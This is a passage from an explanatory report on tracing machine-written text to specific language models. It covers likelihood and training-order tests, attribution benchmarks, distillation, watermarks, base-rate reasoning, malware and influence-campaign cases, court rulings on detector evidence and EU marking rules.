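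One safeguard is to test the winning model by itself. The toy model's own text has an average surprise of 1.040 under that model, while the third model's text averages 1.109. At 1,000 tokens, that difference is about six standard deviations, so the "A or not A" test would rule out the toy model as the source of the third model's text. But the toy model has exactly the third model's probabilities (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) when sampled at a temperature of about 2.4. A poor fit can therefore mean that the source is missing from the list, or that someone changed the winner's sampling settings or fine-tuned it.

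### Imitating each family's writing

Some candidates are closed models whose probabilities an investigator cannot read, so researchers approximate them with substitute models. kNNProxy corrects a substitute with stored examples of machine text, and it can use a separate collection of examples for each candidate. Wong and colleagues made collections from GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B. They scored each test text with all four corrected versions and picked the candidate whose version gave it the highest log-likelihood.

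Accuracy averaged 0.84, compared with 0.25 for guessing. It was 0.94 on Llama 2 and 0.88 on PaLM 2, so it must have averaged about 0.77 on the other two. Most mistakes involved confusing Claude with Llama 2 or PaLM 2. The test included paraphrased and altered texts, but they came from the same benchmark as the collections, and all four models date from 2023.

New versions of a model appear every few months, so a useful method has to recognise a family from releases it has never seen. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a method called ATLAS for this purpose. It uses one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a small set of extra weights for each candidate family:

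1. Train each set of extra weights to raise the probability of texts written by its family. At no point does the training reward the program for naming the right family.
2. Score the text under investigation with every set.
3. At each token, give a family a score of 1 if no other family makes the token more probable, and a lower score the further it falls behind.
4. Average these scores over the text and pick the family with the highest average.

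The third step stops one odd token from deciding the result. In this invented example, families A and B compete over a four-token text.

| | Probability of each of the first three tokens | Probability of the fourth token | Probability of the text | Average token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0000064 | 0.75 |
| Family B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 0.63 |

Model B assigns a four-token text 12.5 times the probability that model A does, although A predicts three of the four tokens better. If each token's influence on the comparison is limited, the text is attributed to A instead. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, this limit raised accuracy on new model versions by about 4.5 percentage points.

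The benchmark covers four versions of each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. ATLAS was trained only on the oldest version of each. The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews, while patents and answers from the Stack Exchange forums served as new genres. The texts were 90 to 220 words long. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 20.

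| Method | Familiar genres and versions | New genres | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| Best of nine other methods | 99.6 | 95.3 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| Binoculars | 45.6 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 32.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 44.4 | 45.3 | 35.2 | 31.9 |

Five methods identify the family almost perfectly under familiar conditions, so those results are a poor guide to performance on future releases. Version changes hurt performance much more than genre changes. The two zero-shot detectors do poorly even under familiar conditions because each reduces a text to a single number, and texts from several families can have the same number. Even the 74.3% applies only to texts that one of the five families wrote, and Ko and colleagues leave other sources to future work.

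### How finely text can separate related models

An open-weight model usually has many close relatives, including other sizes, earlier releases and thousands of private fine-tunes. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measures how well simple classifiers distinguish such relatives. The classifiers use formatting habits, grammar, word and character sequences, and a numerical representation of the text's meaning, but not token probabilities. The table gives results for all of these inputs combined, on unedited text.

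| Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from different families | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Two Llama models | 61.4% to 72.1% | 50% |
| A large model and a smaller student trained to imitate it | 74.6% to 99.6% | 50% |

Modarres and colleagues also fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems at several strengths. Stronger fine-tuning made the models easier to distinguish from the originals, but two Llama versions with neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable from each other. A text might therefore be evidence that some Llama model wrote it while giving little reason to choose one Llama model over another.

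Paraphrasing makes even a model's family harder to identify. Accuracy over the eight families fell from 81.4% to 71.9% after another model paraphrased the texts, and to 55.9% when the researchers also cropped the beginning and end and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy also depended on the task. Classifiers trained on other collections of prompts identified the family for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but for only 35.9% of passages the model had been asked to rewrite. A request to rewrite something fixes most of the content, so the model makes fewer choices that could identify it.

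### Asking a frontier model

An investigator can also ask a strong language model who wrote the text instead of scoring it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues did this in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), using one prompt per text and giving the model no web access, candidate list or writing samples.

The best models now match trained classifiers at distinguishing human from machine writing. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts from 24 public collections, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Pangram flagged none. The models may have seen some of these collections in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories from after their training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

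Desai and colleagues then had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five models to name the source of each text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model answering | Company, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
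| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The "other eight" include the developers of the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models, all of which have open-weight versions, so the method is weakest for the models that an investigator of open-weight text most needs to identify. It also rarely identifies the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the better detectors usually named an older model from the right company. A detector cannot have learned the style of a model released after its training data ends, unless that style carries over from earlier releases.

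The three best detectors misattributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a similar share of texts by GLM-5.3, to Claude. They misattributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.7 and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

### When a model writes like its teacher

One explanation for these mistakes is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The trained model can pick up the other's style along with its abilities. Desai and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu (the developer of GLM) and Alibaba had distilled Claude. They also cite a US government advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax had distilled GPT-5.

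Another explanation is that a detector names a familiar company when it doesn't recognise the source. Desai and colleagues looked for signs of both explanations in the reasons the detectors gave. For most open-weight texts attributed to Claude, the detectors cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, which suggests they were naming a familiar company. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. The three best detectors all noted the same dry wit in these models' texts as in Claude's, and Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening.

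The reasons a model gives for its answer may be rationalisations, and a detector that had already chosen Claude might list Claude's habits whatever the text contained. However, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude while finding far fewer of Claude's traits in them than in K3's texts. Attributing a text to Claude therefore does not automatically lead a detector to list Claude's traits. A separate statistical analysis of writing style also found K3 and GLM-5.3 shifting towards Claude.

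Ko and colleagues ran ATLAS on six public models known to be distilled from GPT, Claude or Gemini, with those three families as candidates. For each student model, ATLAS attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts to the true teacher. Two of the GPT students started from different base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ATLAS attributed both mostly to GPT. Text written with the Llama student could therefore seem to come from an OpenAI model.

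ATLAS also attributed 85.2% of texts by Kimi K2.6 to Claude. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly because ATLAS can choose only among Claude, GPT and Gemini. In their results, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of K2.6's texts to Moonshot. K2.6 may have a recognisable style of its own that is closer to Claude's than to GPT's or Gemini's.

For this experiment, Ko and colleagues let the program reject a text, assigning it to no family, if none of the extra weights made the text more probable than unmodified Qwen2.5-7B did. It rejected at most 0.4% of texts from the recent commercial and open-weight models in the main comparison. The program rejected 68.2% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 74.6% from Granite-3.0-8B, which have no reported link to the three families, but it assigned the rest, between a quarter and a third of each model's texts, to a family that probably had no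 part in producing them.

Modarres and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish a student model's text from its teacher's. The classifiers had labelled examples from both models, and an investigator can produce such examples for any suspected open-weight model by running it. However, the students were smaller versions of models such as Llama and Gemma, so the results don't establish how well the same approach would separate Kimi K3 from Claude.

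### Evidence from the order of the training data

An investigator who can send prompts to a suspect's chatbot may be able to identify the model behind it by measuring how often it agrees with a candidate parent model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared the next tokens that two models choose after random prompts. The test reported a parent only when the agreement was significantly higher than with every unrelated control model. On collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the reported links were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real links. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used only one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number, and matched 59.5% of models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance.

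Agreement can mislead when two developers train on similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, applied Nikolić and colleagues' measure to two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained separately on nearly the same collection and agreed on 79.8% of prompts. One of them agreed with its own fine-tuned version on only 77.1%. A significance test on these figures would have declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme when no relationship exists.)

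Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data instead, because order can differ between two runs even when the data are the same. A model's probability for a passage rises when it trains on that passage, then falls gradually as it trains on others, so passages from late in the run remain slightly more probable than passages from early on.

Developers normally shuffle their data at random before training. A model or text with no connection to the training run is independent of that shuffle, so every order of the passages is equally likely given that model or text. Suppose a suspect's model ranks five training passages from least to most probable in exactly the order in which the candidate model was trained on them. Five passages have 120 possible orders, so an unconnected model would match by chance 1 time in 120, a p-value of 0.008. The test provably controls false positives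 without assumptions about how people write or how similar two models are.

For a suspect model that accepts queries, the test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of training passages and record where each one came in the candidate's training order.
2. Obtain the log-likelihood of each passage under the suspect's model.
3. Subtract its log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model, as the reference-model ratio does.
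4. Compute the rank correlation between the results and the positions.

The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard deviation above zero with 10,000 passages and ten with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but a handful. In three of the exceptions, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Models from other training runs showed no significant correlation. The method also revealed that one widely used Pythia model was mislabelled. It matched the training order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

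If the suspect's service returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities by sampling. With one sampled token for each of three million passages, the test on OLMo-7B still gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

### When there is only the text

With a text found after an incident, there is no model to query, so Kuditipudi and colleagues reversed the procedure and looked for traces of the training order in the text. They tried two methods that differ greatly in how much text and computing power they need.

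The n-gram method relies on models' tendency to repeat phrases from their training data, especially from recent batches. It looks up sequences of up to eight tokens from the suspect text in an index of the training data and counts the matches in each batch. If later batches have more matches, the text probably comes from the model or a version of it that was trained further. Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and built the index from its first 100,000 training batches. The table gives median p-values for that model and for later checkpoints, which stand in for the further-trained versions.

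| Further training after the indexed batches | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million tokens | 19.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 batches | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 batches | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Kuditipudi and colleagues say that the method needs several hundred thousand tokens, but the median p-value was still 0.30 at 640,000 tokens. Collecting 1.28 million tokens would take roughly 43,000 posts of 30 tokens each. The researchers accept that the method cannot trace short snippets and suggest using it to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a given model. The test is even weaker on text sampled at a low temperature, probably because the samples resemble one another.

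The reshuffling method needs far less text. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from near the end of training and repeats the rest of training several times, each time with the same data in a new random order, to produce reference models. If the suspicious text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the reference models.

Most of the experiments used tiny 3-million-parameter models trained on simple children's stories. Repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from as few as 320 tokens of text. But the method lost power, even with 32,000 tokens, after the original model was fine-tuned on as many documents as it saw in 1% of its training run.

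There is less evidence for larger models. The developers of OLMo 2 had already released three versions of each of two models, which differed in the order of their final 50 billion training tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues treated one version of each model as the source and the other two as copies. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

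These figures overstate the evidence because they are based on a normal distribution, although the score's standard deviation is estimated from only two copies. If the underlying likelihoods are normally distributed, a score of three standard deviations, which is assigned a p-value of about 0.001, would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Ranking the three versions instead gives an exact test, but its p-value cannot fall below one third. Reaching 0.01 would require 99 copies, and repeating the last 1% of training 99 times would take about as much compute as training the model again.

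### Who can run these tests, and what a positive result means

Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run these tests. The reshuffling method also requires a late checkpoint and enough computing power to continue training from it. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published their data in order, but many other open-weight developers disclose little about their data, partly out of concern about copyright claims. An outside investigator who suspects one of those developers' models needs the developer's help. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could release the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check a result.

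Where the tests are possible, they avoid two problems of the other methods. A text's presence in the training data does not cause false positives, because a person who wrote it before the run could not have known how the data would be shuffled. The same is true of a very predictable contract or a famous speech. The investigator can also conclude that no candidate fits, because each test evaluates one training run instead of picking the best match among the candidates. An investigator who tests several runs must multiply each p-value by the number of runs.

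A small p-value is evidence that the text depends in some way on the model's training run. The downloaded model or a fine-tuned descendant may have written it. In principle, the text could also come from a student model trained on the downloaded model's outputs, or from a person who copied phrases from them. A large p-value doesn't rule out the downloaded model as the source, particularly if it was fine-tuned before generating the text.

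### Why output watermarks do not bind someone who runs the weights

A watermark would make attribution much easier. In one common design, a secret key selects part of the vocabulary at each position, and the sampling program raises the probability of the selected tokens. Anyone with the key can later count how many of the text's tokens the key selected. A company that hosts a model can watermark every answer because it controls the sampling program.

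Someone who downloads a model's weights supplies their own sampling program and can leave out any watermark that would be added during generation. The absence of such a watermark is therefore no evidence against an open-weight source. Kuditipudi and colleagues exclude these watermarks from their comparison because users can omit them. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), notes more broadly that a watermark usually requires someone to modify the model or the service in advance. Without a watermark, attribution gives only probabilistic conclusions.

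A developer can try to build a watermark into the weights by training the model to produce watermarked text under ordinary sampling. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning often destroyed such watermarks. Developers can also train a model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt, which helps identify a copy of the model behind a chatbot. This method requires sending the prompt to the chatbot, so it cannot show which model produced a given piece of text.

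## What a test result can show in an incident investigation

An investigator starts with texts, such as a few thousand social media posts or a batch of phishing e-mails, and usually a suspicion about where they came from. The investigator may want to conclude that a language model wrote the texts, that the model belongs to a certain family, that it was a particular set of weights, and that a particular person or group ran it. Likelihood scores can give good evidence for the first conclusion, weaker evidence for the second and third, and none for the fourth.

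### How much one flag is worth

Suppose the investigator has 10,000 posts, and an open-weight model wrote 100 of them. The test for that model catches 90% of its posts and wrongly flags 1% of all others, so it flags 90 posts correctly and 99 wrongly. Only 48% of the flagged posts come from that model, although the test classifies 99% of all posts correctly.

The same calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds. Before the test, the odds that a given post came from the model are 1 to 99. A flag is 90 times as likely for one of the model's posts as for any other post (0.90/0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90, making them 90 to 99. The factor of 90 depends on the test, while the starting odds depend on the collection of posts. The table applies the same test to different starting odds.

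| Posts by the suspected model, out of 10,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Chance that a flagged post is the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

A factor of 90 is optimistic for text from a campaign, because log-likelihood sometimes caught only about a tenth of the posts from Dawkins and colleagues' fine-tuned models. A test that catches 10% would flag 10 of the model's 100 posts along with the same 99 others, so about 9% of the flagged posts would be the model's.

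The starting odds have to come from other evidence. An investigator can improve them before scoring anything by narrowing the collection, for example to accounts that registered on the same day or shared the same link. Sometimes a survey gives a rough figure. Radvand and colleagues cite a report that 36% of the abstracts in 7,177 submitted manuscripts contained some AI-generated text, though only 9% of the papers disclosed AI use. If a detector with the same error rates checked those abstracts for machine text of any kind, 98% of its flags would be correct. That figure would not apply to a journal whose authors rarely use AI.

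### Pooling the posts of one account

More text from the same source can make up for low starting odds. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a typical case in which a developer suspects that someone is running a social media bot on her model but has only the account's post history as evidence.

Suppose there are 10,000 accounts with ten posts each, and 100 of the accounts run entirely on the suspected model. The investigator flags an account if the test flags at least five of its ten posts. This rule flags nearly all of the 100 accounts. How many innocent accounts it flags depends on how the 1% of innocent posts that the test wrongly flags are spread among them.

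| Where the false positives fall | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account runs on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all 9,900 innocent accounts | Practically none | Nearly 100% |
| On 990 accounts, each with 10% of its posts flagged | About 2 | 98% |
| On 99 accounts, each with all of its posts flagged | 99 | 50% |

In the last row, pooling achieves almost nothing. The 99 accounts might belong to people who write like the contract writer in the toy model, and testing more of their posts repeats the same mistake. The investigator needs to know the false positive rate per account as well as per post. Estimating the per-account rate takes a calibration set with many human accounts and several posts from each.

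If errors are close to independent across posts, pooling an account's results can make even a weak test useful. If each account has 100 posts, the test that catches only 10% of the model's posts could be combined with a rule that requires at least six flags. This would catch about 94 of the 100 accounts that run on the model and about 5 innocent ones. About 95% of flagged accounts would then run on the model, whereas only 9% of individually flagged posts would come from it.

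Pooling also assumes that one source wrote every post in the account. If that were true, the stronger test would be unlikely to flag exactly three posts out of ten. Only about one innocent account in 9,000 would have that many flags, and a model that wrote all ten posts would almost always produce more. The operator may have written or edited some posts by hand, or switched models, so the investigator should look at which posts the test flagged and when the account published them.

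### When other models cause the false positives

So far, a false positive has meant a flagged post that a person wrote. In an investigation of a particular model, flagged posts from other models are also false positives, and a test with a single threshold set on human writing may flag a large share of other models' posts.

Suppose other models wrote 1,000 of the 9,900 posts that did not come from the suspected model. Suppose also that the test flags half of those 1,000 posts and still flags 1% of the human posts.

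| Source of the post | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 100 | 90 |
| Other models | 1,000 | 500 |
| People | 8,900 | 89 |

A flagged post now has an 87% chance of being machine-written but only a 13% chance of coming from the suspected model. Pooling an account's posts gives much stronger evidence that a machine wrote them but barely changes the chance that they came from the suspected model. With ten posts per account and the five-flag rule, the test would flag the 100 accounts that run on the suspected model, about 623 that run on other models, and practically no human ones.

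Requiring nine flags out of ten would catch about 74 of the accounts using the suspected model and 11 of the others, which raises the chance that a caught account uses the suspected model to 87%. The investigator can choose such a rule only after measuring how often the test flags text from other models, especially close relatives of the suspected model. If the test also flags 90% of a relative's posts, no number of posts will separate the two, though the investigator can still identify the model family.

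### From a family to a set of weights

The number of possible relatives is large. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studied "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models modified so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Its program mapped the links among 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, starting from 1,218 labelled examples and from training datasets known to be censored or uncensored. It classified 11,598 of the models as uncensored, and a manual check of 84 found no errors.

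If all of those 11,598 models were equally likely to have written a text, a test result that multiplies the odds for one model by 90 would still leave less than a 1% chance that it wrote the text. In practice, some models are far more popular than others, and 25 had over a million downloads each. An investigator can therefore use popularity to choose which models to test first, but it is weak evidence that a particular model wrote the text.

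The tests based on training order can trace a text to a training run, but text from any model fine-tuned from the resulting model can be traced to the same run. To identify the exact weights, an investigator usually needs something besides the text, such as the program that called the model or the computer that ran it.

### Cases in which investigators named an open-weight model

The best-documented cases date from 2025. Recorded Future, a security company, investigated a Russian influence network that has set up hundreds of fake news sites (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). ESET, another security company, analysed PromptLock, a program that uses a language model to write the scripts for a ransomware attack (ESET, 2025). Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, a program that steals documents (*UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the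 security and defense sector*, 2025).

| Case | Model named | Evidence for the model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Probably one of two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B | Leaked replies in articles, a script shown on television, a login page, the operator's own remarks | Very likely John Mark Dougan, a US citizen in Moscow, with Russian state support |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | The program's code and the prompts stored in it | Unknown at first, later traced to university researchers |
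| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from Alibaba | The program's calls to Hugging Face | APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with moderate confidence |

In the two malware cases, the analysts had the program that called the model, and the program contained the model's name. Likelihood scores were not part of the evidence identifying the models in any of the cases.

The CopyCop case is closer to this report's subject because the investigators started with published articles. Some articles contained text the model had addressed to its user. The text in one from February 2025 included an offer to rewrite a supplied article as JSON, a structured data format, and gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. At a conference in Moscow, Dougan had mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. Footage from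 an interview with French media showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer.

Recorded Future then looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff date and picked the two most popular uncensored versions. This last step is the weakest, because a model's answer about its own cutoff is often inexact, as the company notes, and a user may not have chosen a popular version. The company also says the parent model is Llama 3.1, but both models it picked derive from the earlier Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version has the matching cutoff of March 2023. If Dougan did fine-tune a model on TASS articles, the model behind the sites would have different weights from any on Hugging Face.

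Likelihood scores might have helped with that step. The candidates are public, and the network has published a lot of text. The leaked replies also reveal part of the prompt, which an investigator normally lacks. An investigator could give the same rewriting task to both candidates and several unrelated models, then check whether the scores of the real articles fit one candidate better than the others. But rewriting is a hard case, as Modarres and colleagues found.

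Identifying a model can reveal little about who used it. In the PromptLock case, ESET correctly found that the program ran gpt-oss-20b locally through Ollama, with prompts written into the code, but this did not indicate whether the author was a criminal or an academic. ESET suspected a proof of concept or unfinished malware. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the company learned two days after its announcement that the program was a research prototype by a doctoral candidate and colleagues at New York University. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, during testing.

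In the LAMEHUG case, a Russian group apparently used a Chinese company's model through a hosting service that anyone can join. The attackers sent the program from a compromised e-mail account and controlled it through legitimate servers they had broken into, so the owners of both were also victims. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (SSSCIP, 2025), the official Ukrainian summary, repeats the assessment, made with moderate confidence, that APT28 was involved. Google, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, also identified APT28 as its user.

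In another investigation, Cato Networks (2025) examined Nytheon AI, a platform that offered uncensored models. The company used code review and network traffic to trace the models to public releases. One still had a recognisable Hugging Face name, "Dark-Champion Instruct Uncensored".

Investigators tend to be less specific about the source model when they don't have the program that called it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an exploit that criminals built to bypass two-factor authentication. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, because the script contained textbook-style formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini, and they named no other. The same report names the exact model used by PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, because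 the program sends its requests to gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

Even a model name in the code may not identify the model that ran locally, because whoever controls the computer can store modified weights under the original name. A request to "gpt-oss-20b" would then go to the modified model. The name is more reliable when a hosting service answers the request, because the service controls which weights it loads.

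### Detector evidence in hearings and courts

Universities have had to weigh detector scores more often than criminal courts have. In January 2026, the Supreme Court of Nassau County, a New York trial court, annulled a misconduct finding against a first-year student in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). The professor had run the student's essay through Turnitin's detector, which gave it an AI score of 100%. The student denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI authorship at zero.

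The court ordered the university to expunge the record. It found that the university had failed to consider the student's two results, had not let him consult an adviser of his choice, and had assigned the appeal to the official who issued the original decision. It also thought the professor had undermined the accusation by writing to the student that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. The court did not rule on whether any of the detectors was accurate.

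The student's results deserved consideration, but they may not have been strong evidence either. If a detector catches 60% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a clean result cuts the odds of machine authorship only by a factor of about 2.5. To weigh conflicting scores, a panel would need each detector's error rates on student essays of that length.

Five days after the New York ruling, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of a doctoral student accused of using AI in an exam. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that faculty had said the answers showed signs of AI use, and that the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision. According to the law firm Steptoe, a federal court in Minnesota also sided with the university's officials when the student sued them. Steptoe contrasts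 the case with the New York one because the New York professor had relied on a detection tool.

The University of Minnesota supports no AI detector, and its guidance, *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors*, recommends that instructors ask students how they completed the work. Radvand and colleagues list Vanderbilt, Pittsburgh and Johns Hopkins as universities that have switched off Turnitin's detector. They also cite publishing and literary-prize organisations that warn against treating the results of nontransparent detectors as conclusive.

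US federal courts have no special rule for detector results, so judges apply the existing standard for expert testimony when an expert witness relies on a detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors judges consider, which include whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and how widely specialists accept it. Mikros argues that current detectors raise concerns under this standard because they produce many false positives for non-native English writers and fail when someone substitutes look-alike letters.

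The error rate is the hardest factor for a likelihood test to satisfy. An expert can report a rate measured on news articles or student essays, but the court needs the rate for writers like the accused and for texts of the same genre and length as the disputed one. Tests based on training order come closest to providing this, because their false positive rate does not depend on the writer.

A party might also present a detector's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for federal courts, has proposed Rule 707 to cover this situation. The latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would require notice to the other side. It defines artificial intelligence to include any machine-based system that makes predictions for human-defined objectives, which would seem to cover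 text detectors.

After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 to study the draft rule further instead of recommending it. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee above it agreed in June. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions a small conference on the draft planned for autumn 2026. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant.

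### What the EU's marking duty asks of open-weight providers

A legal duty to mark machine text could save investigators some of this work. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that it can be detected as artificially generated. The duty applies as far as marking is technically feasible and excludes tools that only assist with standard editing. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies from August 2026.

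The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from Article 50. However, the duty to mark text falls on the provider of a system, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. A company that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights therefore has to mark the chatbot's text. A developer who publishes only the weights arguably does not, though the Act's preamble suggests that developers can build marking into a model to help the companies that use it.

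Watermarking will do little to identify text from a covert campaign, because the operator can run the model's weights privately and leave the watermark out. Companies can also have commercial reasons not to watermark. Radvand and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not.

### Records that would make tracing easier

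Model developers could help most by keeping the order of the training data and a checkpoint from late in the run, which the training-order tests need. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers often train in several phases and shuffle the data separately in each, so the record should also show where each phase begins.

Developers who release weights cannot see how people use them. When Carrier Management (2026) asked about responsibility for later abuse of open models, a Meta spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to the company's protection tools and responsible use guide.

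Hosting services have better records, since they can log the account, time, prompt, settings and model version. LAMEHUG's prompts, for example, were fixed in the program, so a host that kept its logs could in principle search for those prompts and find the account that sent them. Such logs would also hold ordinary users' private requests, so a host would need limits on how long it keeps them and who can search them. When someone runs a model through Ollama on their own computer, any log stays on that computer.

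If investigators obtain the computer, they can identify the model's weights without statistics by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. ESET published the hashes of the PromptLock samples so that others could recognise them. If the hash of a seized model file matches that of a public release, investigators know which weights were on the machine. If the hashes differ, the file may be a fine-tuned or compressed version of a public model, and comparing the weights directly may still reveal which one.

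Preserved prompts and settings help even when an investigator only suspects which model generated a text. With the prompt, temperature and truncation rule, the investigator can score the text under the conditions that would have produced it, which removes two of the main sources of error. They may also be able to rerun the model. If the recorded temperature is near zero, the right weights should nearly reproduce the text. A long match would be much stronger evidence than a score, unless the text is a well-known passage that many models can reproduce.

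Platforms can preserve each account's full post history with timestamps, and keep the original characters because cleaning or reformatting a text changes its score. Investigators should record the threshold they set in advance and every candidate model they tried, so that others can correct for the number of tests. Writers who might be accused benefit from keeping their drafts, which give a panel direct evidence of how they produced the text.
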